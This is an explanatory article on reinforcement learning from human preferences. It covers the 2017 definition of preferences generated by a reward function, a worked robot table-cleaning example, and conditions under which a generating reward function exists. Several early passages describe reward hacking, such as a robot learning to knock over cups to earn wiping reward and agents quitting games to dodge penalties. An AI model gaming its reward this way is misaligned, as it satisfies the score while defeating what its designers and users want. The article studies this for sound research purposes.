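# Preferences Generated by a Reward Function, and When an Agent Can Be Evaluated by Reward

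## Agents, rewards and comparisons of behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function, the rule that assigns this reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning a reward function from human choices instead. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and the reward function is learned from those choices. In the paper, a person's preferences are "generated by" a reward function if, of two equally long stretches of behaviour, the person always prefers the one with the higher total reward. The paper uses this definition to separate two ways of judging a trained agent: by the reward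 it collects when the experimenter knows the reward function, and by people's opinion of its behaviour when nobody does.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the 2017 paper called its subject preference-based reinforcement learning, although later writers often cite it as a founding reference for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that came into use some years afterwards. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), early applications were often control problems, and most people first heard of the technique through ChatGPT. RLHF is now one component of post-training, the stages that turn a language model that only continues text into a useful assistant.

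### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. For example, a robot that cleans a kitchen table after dinner is an agent, and the table is part of its environment. At each moment t, the robot receives an observation oₜ (a camera picture of the table) and responds with an action aₜ (a movement of its arm). The action may change the table, and the robot then receives the next picture. An observation and the action that follows it, (o, a), form a step. A trajectory is a run of consecutive steps, and a trajectory segment, written σ, is a short stretch of a trajectory. An episode is a whole run from its natural beginning to its end, such as one evening's cleaning. The policy π is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. It may assign each observation a single action or a probability for each possible action.

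A reward function r gives each step a number, r(o, a). Suppose only three kinds of step occur at the table: a wipe that removes a dirty patch earns 1, a pause earns 0, and a movement that knocks over a cup earns −2. A robot that pauses, wipes twice and then knocks over a cup collects a total reward of 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Most reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the four steps above total 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 − 1.458 = 0.252. If the accident comes first and the pause last, the total is −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0 = −0.29. Without discounting, the total is zero in either order. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a run has no end.

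Chance usually affects what happens, so one evening is a poor test of a policy. The expected return of a policy is its average total reward per episode. In this example, each evening is an episode of ten steps, without discounting. A careful policy wipes six patches every evening and pauses for the other four steps, so its expected return is 6. A hasty policy wipes seven patches every evening. On half of the evenings it pauses for the other three steps, for a return of 7, and on the other half it knocks over three cups, for a return of 1. Its expected return is therefore 4.

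A state is the full condition of the environment, of which an observation may show only a part. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent keeps to a given policy. It does not include reward the agent has already earned. Under the careful policy, a table with six dirty patches therefore has a higher value than a spotless one, where nothing remains to wipe, even though the owner wants a spotless table. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

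### Tasks without a written reward function

The three numbers for the table are wrong, although they look sensible. Suppose that knocking over a cup leaves three wet patches. Knocking it over and wiping up afterwards earns −2 + 3 = 1, while four pauses at a clean table earn 0. A robot that maximises total reward will therefore learn to knock over cups. A heavier penalty would stop this, but the robot could still find other ways to earn reward that the designer did not intend.

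Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem with the examples of a robot cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward function has to work from the robot's sensors, and it is unclear how to get from sensor readings to "clean" or "scrambled". A simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. This is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases from the literature, including agents that chased intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

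An agent can instead learn from a person's demonstrations. Imitation learning copies them, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain them. Both need someone who can perform the task, which rules them out for, for example, a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce, but rewarding the agent by hand is impractical because a modern system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore use a limited number of human judgements to learn a reward function, which then rates the rest of the agent's behaviour.

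A judgement could be a score or a comparison. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses comparisons mainly because, in the researchers' experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in simulated robot tasks and tasks with no reward function. The paper also reports a test in which a program supplied either comparisons or exact total rewards. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact totals were hard to predict. In Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. Because a program gave the answers, the test is evidence about how easily a reward model learns from each format, but not about how reliably people use a scale.

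Christiano and colleagues also had to choose how much behaviour to show in each comparison. A single frame gives a person little to go on, and a whole episode takes a long time to watch. They found that longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

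### The 2017 training method

The method trains two neural networks, a policy π and a reward model r̂, which estimates the reward for each step. Three processes run at once. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the rewards that r̂ predicts. In the second, the system picks pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips of 1 to 2 seconds. The person sees less than 1% of what the agent does. They mark one clip as better, call the two equally good, or say that they cannot compare them. The system discards the pairs that the person cannot compare. The third process fits r̂ to all the answers so far, using a statistical model in which the person is more likely to prefer a clip the more its summed reward exceeds the other's.

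The processes have to overlap because the policy keeps reaching situations that earlier clips did not contain. In the game Pong, an agent whose comparisons all came from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same loop as three repeated steps: sampling new comparisons of recent behaviour, fitting the reward model, and training the policy on the learned reward.

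### Comparing trajectories before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One group, Cheng et al. (2011), worked with single decisions in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. They made trial runs of a policy from a given state and used them to learn a ranking of the actions available there.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, compared whole trajectories. They were interested in swarm robotics, where many small robots act together. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve without knowing what to reward in each robot, and swarm simulators are slow and inaccurate. In their method, the robot repeatedly demonstrates a policy, and an expert ranks each demonstration against earlier ones. An algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, and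 the robot uses that estimate to find a new policy to demonstrate.

The estimate was already close to the form of a summed reward, in which the worth of a trajectory is the sum of the worth of its steps. This form was convenient for learning from a few dozen rankings. Clustering grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into types. The algorithm then calculated the fraction of time that the robot spent in each type during a demonstration, gave each type a weight, and added up the weighted fractions. Multiplying this score by the number of time steps gives the sum of the weights for each step, regardless of their order.

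A year later, the same group (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) reduced the expert's work in *APRIL* (2012). The expert compared each new demonstration only with the best one so far, and the algorithm chose demonstrations to make each answer as useful as possible. On two small test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient, it needed about 15 rankings to match an inverse reinforcement learning method that had started from an expert's own trajectory. No human expert took part in these tests. For the car, a fixed rule ranked higher the trajectory that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, came closer to it. Both papers end by raising the possibility that an expert may like or dislike a fragment of a trajectory rather than the whole.

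Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked about fragments directly. A trajectory preference query presents two short trajectories that begin in the same state, and the expert indicates which is closer to the desired behaviour. The fragments were 10 steps long in the hill-driving task and 300 in the bicycle-balancing task, where 300 steps amount to a few seconds of riding. They argued that short fragments are easier for an expert to assess and don't require the expert to know how well a whole policy performs. Here too, a program answered the queries, by comparing each fragment with what a hand-designed target policy would have done from the same starting point.

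Such queries require a simulator that the learner can set to any state it chooses, and a supply of sensible states to choose from. Christiano and colleagues otherwise follow this method of querying closely, but they used neither. They point out that in environments as complicated as theirs, the agent could never reach most states picked at random, and good behaviour passes through only a small fraction of the possible states. They instead took segments from states the agent had already visited, and they add in the published conference version that two segments almost never start from the same state.

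Comparisons are harder to interpret when the clips start from different states, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. In one four-step clip of the table-wiping robot, the table is filthy, and the robot wipes three patches and pauses once, for a summed reward of 3. In another, only one patch is left, and the robot wipes it and then pauses three times, for a summed reward of 1. Someone who judges by how much was cleaned prefers the first clip, but someone who judges by how well the robot used its opportunities may prefer the second, in which it did everything there was to do. If both clips began with the table in the same state, neither robot would have the advantage of more patches to wipe. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm overcomes this difficulty even when the people comparing clips know nothing about how it works. Some later researchers still keep the starting conditions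 equal. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with identical start locations, goal locations and obstacles.

### Judging the trained agent

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the experimenter measures an agent's performance by adding up its rewards. An agent that learns from comparisons never receives the true reward, and the tasks that motivate the method have no reward function to consult. Christiano and colleagues therefore evaluate such agents in two ways. If the experimenter knows a reward function that generates the preferences, quantitative evaluation scores the agent by the total reward it collects under that function. If no such function is available, the evaluation is qualitative, and a person judges how well the agent's behaviour fulfils a goal stated in natural language.

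## What the definition says, clause by clause

Quantitative evaluation rests on the word "generates", which Christiano and colleagues define as follows. Write σ¹ ≻ σ² if the person prefers segment σ¹ to segment σ², where both segments have k steps. A reward function r generates the preferences ≻ if

σ¹ ≻ σ² whenever r(o¹₀, a¹₀) + … + r(o¹ₖ₋₁, a¹ₖ₋₁) > r(o²₀, a²₀) + … + r(o²ₖ₋₁, a²ₖ₋₁).

The superscripts number the segments and the subscripts number the steps. If R(σ) is the summed reward of a segment, the condition is that σ¹ ≻ σ² whenever R(σ¹) > R(σ²). Much of the later literature calls R(σ) the partial return. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) explain in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that "partial" means the return covers a finite piece of behaviour rather than an endless trajectory.

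The word "generated" suggests that the rewards come first and the choices follow from them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) uses the word in that sense, for preferences that arise from a true reward function. The 2017 definition requires only that the preferences agree with the sums of rewards, so a person can satisfy it without ever having thought of a number.

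The table-cleaning robot serves as the example again, with new numbers that represent what its owner wants. A wipe earns 2, an idle step earns 0, and knocking over a cup earns −5. These three kinds of step can form 27 segments of length 3. If order is ignored, there are ten combinations, each with a different sum.

| Steps in the segment | Summed reward | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wipes | 6 | 1 |
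| 2 wipes, 1 idle | 4 | 3 |
| 1 wipe, 2 idle | 2 | 3 |
| 3 idle | 0 | 1 |
| 2 wipes, 1 cup | −1 | 3 |
| 1 wipe, 1 idle, 1 cup | −3 | 6 |
| 2 idle, 1 cup | −5 | 3 |
| 1 wipe, 2 cups | −8 | 3 |
| 1 idle, 2 cups | −10 | 3 |
| 3 cups | −15 | 1 |

If this reward function generates the owner's preferences, she prefers any segment in the table to any segment in a lower row. For example, she would rather watch the robot do nothing for three steps than see it wipe twice and knock over a cup.

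### The conditions in the definition

Both segments have the same length. If lengths could differ, a segment might be preferred just because it is longer. Two wipes earn 4 and three idle steps earn 0, so the wipes are better. Adding 5 to the reward for every kind of step changes the totals to 14 and 15, so idling becomes better. When both segments have k steps, the same change adds 5k to both sums and affects no comparison. The researchers fixed the clip length within each task, at 25 steps in the Atari games and between 15 and 60 in the robot tasks, depending on the robot. Some later definitions, including Marklund and Van Roy's, allow unequal lengths. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) even allows comparisons with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero. A preference for a single wipe over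 the empty trajectory shows that the wipe has a positive reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot establish.

The definition leaves open whether r has to work for one value of k or for all of them, and this can matter. Suppose the owner ranks segments of any length as the table does, first by the number of broken cups and then by the number of wipes. The reward function generates her preferences for k = 3 but not for k = 4, where three wipes and a broken cup earn 1, more than four idle steps earn. A heavier penalty would fix this, but it has to exceed 2(k − 1), the reward for wiping at the other k − 1 steps, so no single penalty works for every length.

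Every step in the segment has the same weight. Christiano and colleagues use the same undiscounted sum in the statistical model they fit to people's answers. They write in a footnote that this could be interpreted as treating the person as indifferent about when things happen in the segment, and that it would be equally reasonable to discount, or to infer how the person discounts. They trained their agents with discounting, at a factor of 0.995 in the robot tasks and 0.99 in Atari, so the agents maximised a slightly different total from the one the comparisons were supposed to reflect.

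Some researchers also discount rewards within the comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) scores a segment by its discounted reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that uses programs to simulate imperfect human teachers, includes a "myopic" teacher that discounts in the opposite direction. It gives the most weight to the end of the clip, since a person may remember that part best. The choice can reverse a preference. Without discounting, the segments wipe, idle, cup and cup, idle, wipe both earn −3. With ordinary discounting at 0.9, the segment that ends with the accident earns −2.05 and the one that begins with it earns −3.38. The myopic teacher's weights swap these two figures, so it prefers the segment that begins with the accident.

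The reward for a step depends only on the observation and the action at that step. This is restrictive when an observation leaves something out. A still picture of a tilted cup does not show whether the cup is falling over or righting itself, so r must give both cases the same reward for the same action. In the Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues made the reward a function of the preceding four observations. They suggest that in other environments it could depend on the whole sequence of observations. The opposite problem arises when r includes something the person cannot see. The robot tasks originally penalised large torques (turning forces at the joints), but the researchers removed these penalties because torques are not directly visible in a clip.

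Letting the reward depend on the past weakens the definition. If r can depend on everything since the segment began, any score for a whole segment can be written as a sum of rewards by giving 0 to every step except the last, which gets the entire score. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, allow such rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, exclude them, arguing that a reward normally expresses the immediate worth of a situation and that history-based rewards may not be reasonable to learn because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length.

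The definition also requires that the person always prefer the greater sum, so a single choice of the lower one breaks the condition. The 2017 training method allows for error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The symbol ≻ therefore has to stand for the preferences behind the answers, not the answers themselves. Skalse and colleagues define the two separately, as a noiseless order of trajectories and a noisy process of comparison.

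Finally, the condition covers every pair of segments of length k, including pairs that nobody will ever compare. In the robot tasks, people answered 700 queries, a tiny sample of the possible pairs. Taken literally, the definition even includes segments that could not occur, such as one in which the table goes from filthy to spotless between two pictures while the robot is idle. Skalse and colleagues restrict their orders to possible trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares individual trajectories only if they start in the same state.

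Two of the teachers in "B-Pref" do not cover every pair. One skips a query if both sums are below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0 it would not choose between one broken cup and three. Another calls two segments equal if their sums are close. With a threshold of 2.5, it would call one wipe and two idle steps (2) equal to three idle steps (0), and three idle steps equal to two wipes and a broken cup (−1), but it would still prefer the first of these segments to the last.

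### "Whenever" runs in one direction

A greater sum implies a preference, but the definition does not require the converse. If two sums are equal, the person may prefer either segment or neither. The 27 segments of length 3 form 351 pairs. In 318 of these, the sums differ, so the owner's preference is fixed. The other 33 pairs are ties, and she can settle each in three ways. One reward function therefore generates 3³³, or about 5.6 quadrillion, different sets of preferences.

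Some of these are incoherent. Three segments each contain two wipes and one idle step, and each earns 4. The owner could prefer idling last to idling in the middle, idling in the middle to idling first, and idling first to idling last. These preferences are circular, but r still generates them.

Ties are common in Atari games that seldom give points, because two segments often both have a reward of zero. In these cases the synthetic oracle, the program that replaced the human in some of the 2017 experiments, reported indifference. Lee and colleagues' ideal teacher instead picks the first segment if its sum is greater and the second otherwise. If it is shown two tied segments and then shown them again in reverse order, it picks the second one shown each time, so its answers contradict each other. The two programs agree on all pairs with different sums. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing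 work assumes an undiscounted sum, and notes that a person could prefer one of two tied segments because of the state it ends in.

The extreme case is a constant reward function. If every step earns the same number c, every segment of length k earns kc. No sum is ever greater than another, so the condition never applies and is vacuously true. A constant reward function therefore generates every possible set of preferences, whether the owner likes clean tables or broken cups. Under a literal reading of the definition, the answer to "Is there a reward function that generates these preferences?" is always yes.

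One remedy is to name a particular reward function that is not constant. The claim that the values 2, 0 and −5 generate the owner's preferences has content, because 318 comparisons could refute it. Christiano and colleagues use the definition in much this way, with a known r. However, a non-constant reward function can still miss much of what a person wants. For the owner who puts cups first and counts wipes only to break ties, a reward function that gives −1 for a broken cup and 0 for anything else generates her preferences in the literal sense, because a greater sum always means fewer broken cups. It determines 242 of the 351 comparisons. But a robot that stands idle all evening and a robot that wipes at every step both earn 0, the highest possible total, even though the owner much prefers the second.

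The 2017 contractors had instructions of this form. When comparing clips of the one-legged Hopper robot, they were to look first at how far its centre moved to the right and, if the clips were roughly tied, at how high its centre was.

The other remedy is to strengthen the definition to the two-way reading, in which σ¹ ≻ σ² if and only if R(σ¹) > R(σ²). If two segments have equal sums, neither can be preferred to the other. Circular preferences are impossible because R(σ¹) > R(σ²) > R(σ³) > R(σ¹) cannot hold. A constant reward function generates only complete indifference. The reward function that counts only cups no longer generates the cups-first owner's preferences, but the values 2, 0 and −5 still do for segments of length 3. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that when choices involve chance, there may be no reward function that generates preferences with a tie-breaking rule. For example,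 the robot's owner would refuse any added risk of a broken cup in exchange for an extra wipe, but under any finite penalty for breaking a cup, a small enough risk is worth taking.

Later formal work generally uses "if and only if". Skalse and colleagues and Muslimani and colleagues apply it to discounted returns, and Colaço Carr and colleagues apply it to expected returns. Abel and colleagues start from the preferences. If the person prefers one trajectory to another, its return must be greater, and if she is indifferent between them, their returns must be equal. A constant reward function therefore fails if she has any strict preference. Their orderings can omit some pairs of trajectories. If an ordering includes every pair, the condition also guarantees that the person prefers the trajectory with the greater return, because preferring the other one or being indifferent would contradict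 the returns.

The synthetic oracle is further evidence that Christiano and colleagues intended the two-way reading. They describe its preferences as exactly reflecting the reward, and it reports indifference when the sums are equal. From here on, "a generating reward function exists" means that one exists under the two-way reading.

### What summed reward ignores

Addition gives the same result in any order, so the sum can be regrouped by kind of step. Let nₓ(σ) be the number of times that step x occurs in segment σ. Then

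R(σ) = Σₓ nₓ(σ) r(x).

For the robot, the summed reward is twice the number of wipes minus five times the number of broken cups. Summed reward depends on a segment only through its step counts nₓ(σ), so two segments with the same step counts tie under every reward function. Segments with different step counts can also tie. With the robot's rewards, this first happens at length 7, where five wipes and two broken cups earn 0, the same as seven idle steps.

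The order of the steps therefore doesn't affect the sum. A robot that knocks over a cup and then wipes twice has the same sum, −1, as one that wipes twice and then knocks over a cup. The owner may well prefer the first because it cleaned up after itself. If "wipe" is a single kind of step, no reward function can generate that preference under the two-way reading. But if the camera shows the spill, wiping a spill and wiping an old stain are different observation-action pairs, so the two robots' step counts differ and r can reward wiping the spill more. How much order a reward function can capture depends on how much of the past the observation shows.

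In some tasks, success depends on the order of events. *RLAF* (2025) generates comparisons of segments with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur and so tracks progress through the task. The true objective in that paper depends on the history as well as the current state.

Summed reward also doesn't account for interactions between steps. Replacing an idle step with a wipe adds 2 to the sum, whatever else the segment contains. If the owner prefers idle, idle, wipe to three idle steps, then r(wipe) must be greater than r(idle). But after a cup has broken, she prefers the robot to stay still, because wiping would spread the glass. So she prefers cup, idle, idle to cup, idle, wipe, which requires r(idle) to be greater than r(wipe). No reward function can satisfy both requirements, again unless the observation shows the glass.

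A sum of rewards cannot always express preferences that depend only on how often each kind of step occurs. Suppose an owner minds whether a cup breaks but not how many do. She prefers three idle steps to two idle steps and a broken cup, which requires r(idle) > r(cup). She is also indifferent between one broken cup with two idle steps and two broken cups with one idle step, which requires r(idle) = r(cup). No reward function can satisfy both conditions. Colaço Carr and colleagues define a broad class of preferences that depend only on how often each observation-action pair occurs, with optional weights for time. This class includes tie-breaking rules that no reward function can express.

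A separate reward for each step can express some preferences that seem to depend on interactions between steps. In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep its tip close to a target. Contractors were instructed to rate a clip where the tip is near the target for part of the time and far for the rest as worse than one where it stays at an intermediate distance throughout. If the penalty at each step is the distance itself, one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 tie with two steps at distance 1. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the totals are −4 and −2, so the steady arm scores higher. The reward for each step only has to fall more steeply as the distance grows.

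### Correlation, whole-segment scores and designed rewards

A reward function can agree with a person most of the time without generating her preferences. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the two agree. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. Let X₀ be the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)). It ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

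Four of the robot's segments have sums of 6, 2, 0 and −1, and their owner agrees with this ranking except that she prefers the last to the third. She agrees on five of the six pairs and disagrees on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That is a strong correlation, but under the 2017 definition the reward function does not generate her preferences. The two approaches differ most on a constant reward function, which always satisfies the literal definition. If the person ranks no two segments as equal, the coefficient for a constant reward function is 0/0, so it is undefined.

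A person or program might also score a whole segment in a way that cannot be divided among its steps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats functions from trajectories to real numbers as a separate way of specifying objectives. These functions can express every ordering of policies that rewards for single steps can. Comparisons depend only on how the scores rank the segments. If a judge scores each segment by the exponential of its summed reward, the scores do not add up step by step, but they rank the segments exactly as the sums do, so r generates the judge's preferences.

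Conversely, a formula can contain a sum without being a sum over separate steps. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds up one score for each prefix of a trajectory, meaning everything from the beginning up to a given moment, so each score can depend on the order of all the earlier steps.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a score called the bootstrapped return, which is the summed reward plus an estimate V of the reward still to come from the final state. In their example, a robot's owner wants it to reach a treasure quickly, so each step has a small negative reward. One clip has a total reward of -1 and a longer one has -2, but a sensible person could prefer the longer clip because it may bring the robot closer to the treasure. If both segments start in the same state and every action has a certain outcome, the change in V at each step can be added to that step's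 reward. The bootstrapped return is then the sum of these adjusted rewards plus the value of the starting state, which is the same for both segments and does not affect the comparison. If the starting states differ, as they almost always did in 2017, their values do not cancel, and the score is in general not a sum over steps. The 2017 contractors were instructed to judge only the events they saw in the clip, which discouraged them from estimating future reward.

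A designer can write a reward function without asking anyone to compare segments. Every reward function ranks segments and so generates preferences, but these may not match the preferences of the people it is meant to serve. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who first has a task in mind and then writes a reward function to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. Alice may know exactly what the task is and still write a reward function that fails to convey it.

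Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 4, so this reward function ranks it above staying parked. Only the passengers can say whether they agree with that ranking. In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of an expert. Their rate of successful choices rose by 41% when they could see how well each function matched the expert's rankings.

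## When a generating reward function exists

The table-cleaning robot now has a cloth that it can rinse, and its owner compares segments of two steps. She likes a wipe followed by a rinse best. She prefers it to two wipes, because the second wipe smears dirt over the table, and to two rinses, because they leave the table dirty. If a reward function r generated these preferences, it would have to satisfy

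r(wipe) + r(rinse) > 2r(wipe), and so r(rinse) > r(wipe), and

r(wipe) + r(rinse) > 2r(rinse), and so r(wipe) > r(rinse).

No pair of numbers does both. Yet the preferences are not circular, because the owner can rank wipe–rinse first, rinse–wipe second, two wipes third and two rinses last. A transitive ranking therefore does not guarantee that a generating reward function exists.

### The pooled-counts condition

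The contradiction is easier to see if we pool the steps from the preferred segments and, separately, those from the rejected segments. The preferred segment is wipe–rinse both times, so the preferred pool contains two wipes and two rinses. The rejected pool contains the same steps, two wipes from one comparison and two rinses from the other, so every reward function gives the two pools the same total. But a generating reward function would have to give the preferred segment the greater sum in each comparison, and so the preferred pool the greater total.

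Every case in which no generating reward function exists has this form. Write σ¹ ≿ σ² for a weak preference, which means that the person either prefers σ¹ or is indifferent. Take a finite set of segments of length k and a complete ordering of them, so that for any two segments there is a weak preference in at least one direction. A generating reward function exists if and only if there is no list of weak preferences

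α₁ ≿ β₁, α₂ ≿ β₂, …, αₘ ≿ βₘ,

at least one of them strict, in which every kind of step x occurs equally often on both sides:

nₓ(α₁) + … + nₓ(αₘ) = nₓ(β₁) + … + nₓ(βₘ).

The same comparison may appear in the list more than once.

Several earlier results are special cases. A single strict preference between two segments with the same step counts violates the condition, so the order of steps cannot matter. A circle of preferences also violates it, because each segment in the circle appears once on each side. The list includes weak preferences because indifference can also cause a contradiction. The owner who minds whether a cup breaks but not how many do strictly prefers no broken cups to one, and weakly prefers two to one. Pooling these two preferences gives four idle steps and two broken cups on each side.

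One direction of the proof assumes that r generates the preferences. Then R(αᵢ) ≥ R(βᵢ) for every comparison in the list, with strict inequality at least once. Summing these inequalities gives the left-hand segments a greater total reward than the right-hand segments, which is impossible if the pools are identical.

The other half uses linear algebra. For each comparison α ≿ β, let d be the vector of α's step counts minus β's, with one entry for each kind of step. If the entries are in the order wipe, rinse, then preferring wipe–rinse to two wipes gives d = (−1, 1), and preferring wipe–rinse to two rinses gives d = (1, −1). Let r·d be the sum of the entries of d, each multiplied by the reward for that kind of step. A generating reward function must satisfy r·d > 0 for every strict preference and r·d ≥ 0 for every weak one. Indifference contributes both d and −d, so r·d must be 0.

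A theorem of the alternative is a result that gives two possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For a finite system of linear inequalities like this one, either a solution r exists, or there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, at least one of them positive on a strict preference, such that

λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λₘdₘ = 0.

In the example, both multipliers are 1. Because step counts are whole numbers, the multipliers can be whole numbers too, and a comparison with a multiplier of 3 appears three times in the list. The equation then means that the two pools have identical step counts. If no such list exists, a solution r exists. This r gives preferred segments greater sums and equally good segments equal sums. Because the ordering is complete, r satisfies the two-way reading.

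Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, can find either the rewards or the multipliers. The list never needs more distinct comparisons than there are kinds of step, though it may need to repeat some.

### Contradictions spread over several comparisons

Checking only segments that share a step would be convenient. If two segments share a step, replacing it in both with another step should not reverse the preference between them. The cloth owner's preferences fail this test. She prefers wipe–rinse to two wipes, and these segments share a wipe. If a rinse replaces that wipe in both, she would have to prefer two rinses to a rinse and a wipe, but she does not.

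Conder, Marshall and Slinko's *Orders on Multisets and Discrete Cones* calls this rule the independence of equal submultisets. A multiset is a collection that may contain several copies of the same item. A segment is a multiset of steps if we ignore their order. Sertel and Slinko's *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets* gives as examples bundles of goods, committees with members from several parties, and streams of income.

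Sertel and Slinko prove in *Ranking Committees, Words or Multisets* that with three kinds of item, every ranking without ties that obeys the rule comes from giving each item a value and adding up the values. With four or more kinds, some rankings that obey the rule do not come from any such sum.

A robot that can scrub, wipe, rinse and idle is enough for an example. The owner likes a scrub more than a wipe, a wipe more than a rinse, and a rinse more than an idle step. She also has these three preferences between two-step segments, whatever the order of the steps:

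| Preferred | Other | What the rewards must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 wipes | 1 scrub, 1 rinse | The gap from wipe to rinse exceeds the gap from scrub to wipe |
| 2 rinses | 1 wipe, 1 idle | The gap from rinse to idle exceeds the gap from wipe to rinse |
| 1 scrub, 1 idle | 1 wipe, 1 rinse | The gap from scrub to wipe exceeds the gap from rinse to idle |

Any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three together are circular, because each column of segments contains one scrub, two wipes, two rinses and one idle step. The three preferences still fit into a ranking of all ten possible combinations that obeys the rule about shared steps: scrub–scrub, scrub–wipe, wipe–wipe, scrub–rinse, scrub–idle, wipe–rinse, rinse–rinse, wipe–idle, rinse–idle, idle–idle.

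The problem appears in longer segments. Suppose a six-step segment consists of the three preferred pairs in the table, and we replace each pair in turn: the two wipes with a scrub and a rinse, the two rinses with a wipe and an idle step, and the scrub and idle step with a wipe and a rinse. If the owner applies her ranking of pairs inside longer segments, each replacement makes the segment worse. But the final segment has the same step counts as the original, so by her own standards it should be just as good. Sertel and Slinko prove that no ranking of this kind extends to sufficiently long collections without breaking the rule. So a person's comparisons of short clips may look more orderly than her comparisons of long ones would.

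### The origin of the condition in probability theory

The pooled-counts condition closely resembles one in the theory of subjective probability. Suppose someone can say which of any two events is more likely but gives no numbers. Bruno de Finetti proposed that this judgement should not change when both events are combined with a third that overlaps neither. He asked whether this and a few other simple requirements guarantee that some assignment of probabilities matches the person's ordering. Heifetz and Mongin (1998) recount that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959, by a counterexample, that they do not, and supplied the missing condition.

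Their counterexample has five possible outcomes, numbered 1 to 5. Conder and Slinko (2003), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture*, set out the four judgements that cause the trouble. The person considers

- 1 or 3 more likely than 2, 4 or 5
- 2 or 4 more likely than 1 or 5
- 2 or 5 more likely than 3 or 4
- 4 or 5 more likely than 2.

On each side of the list, outcomes 1 and 3 appear once and outcomes 2, 4 and 5 appear twice. The two sides must therefore have the same total probability, but the comparisons would make the left total greater, so no probability matches this ordering. With fewer than five outcomes, every ordering that meets de Finetti's requirements has a matching probability.

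Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that excluding all such lists is necessary and sufficient. According to Conder and Slinko, their conditions implicitly involved multisets, which were not widely understood at the time, and Scott's reformulation in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964) made the conditions clearer. Peter Fishburn conjectured that, for n outcomes with n at least 5, checking lists of up to n − 1 different comparisons was enough. Conder and Slinko refuted this by constructing an ordering of events with seven outcomes whose smallest contradiction needs seven comparisons.

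Neither the 1959 paper nor Scott's is about agents or rewards, but the same argument gives the version for segments, with kinds of step in place of outcomes and rewards in place of probabilities. Unlike an event, a segment can contain the same kind of step several times. Rewards can also be negative and need not add up to 1, as probabilities must.

### Preferences over lotteries

So far, the person has compared segments that they see in full. In a random environment, a policy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. A reward function that ranks every segment correctly may still rank lotteries wrongly.

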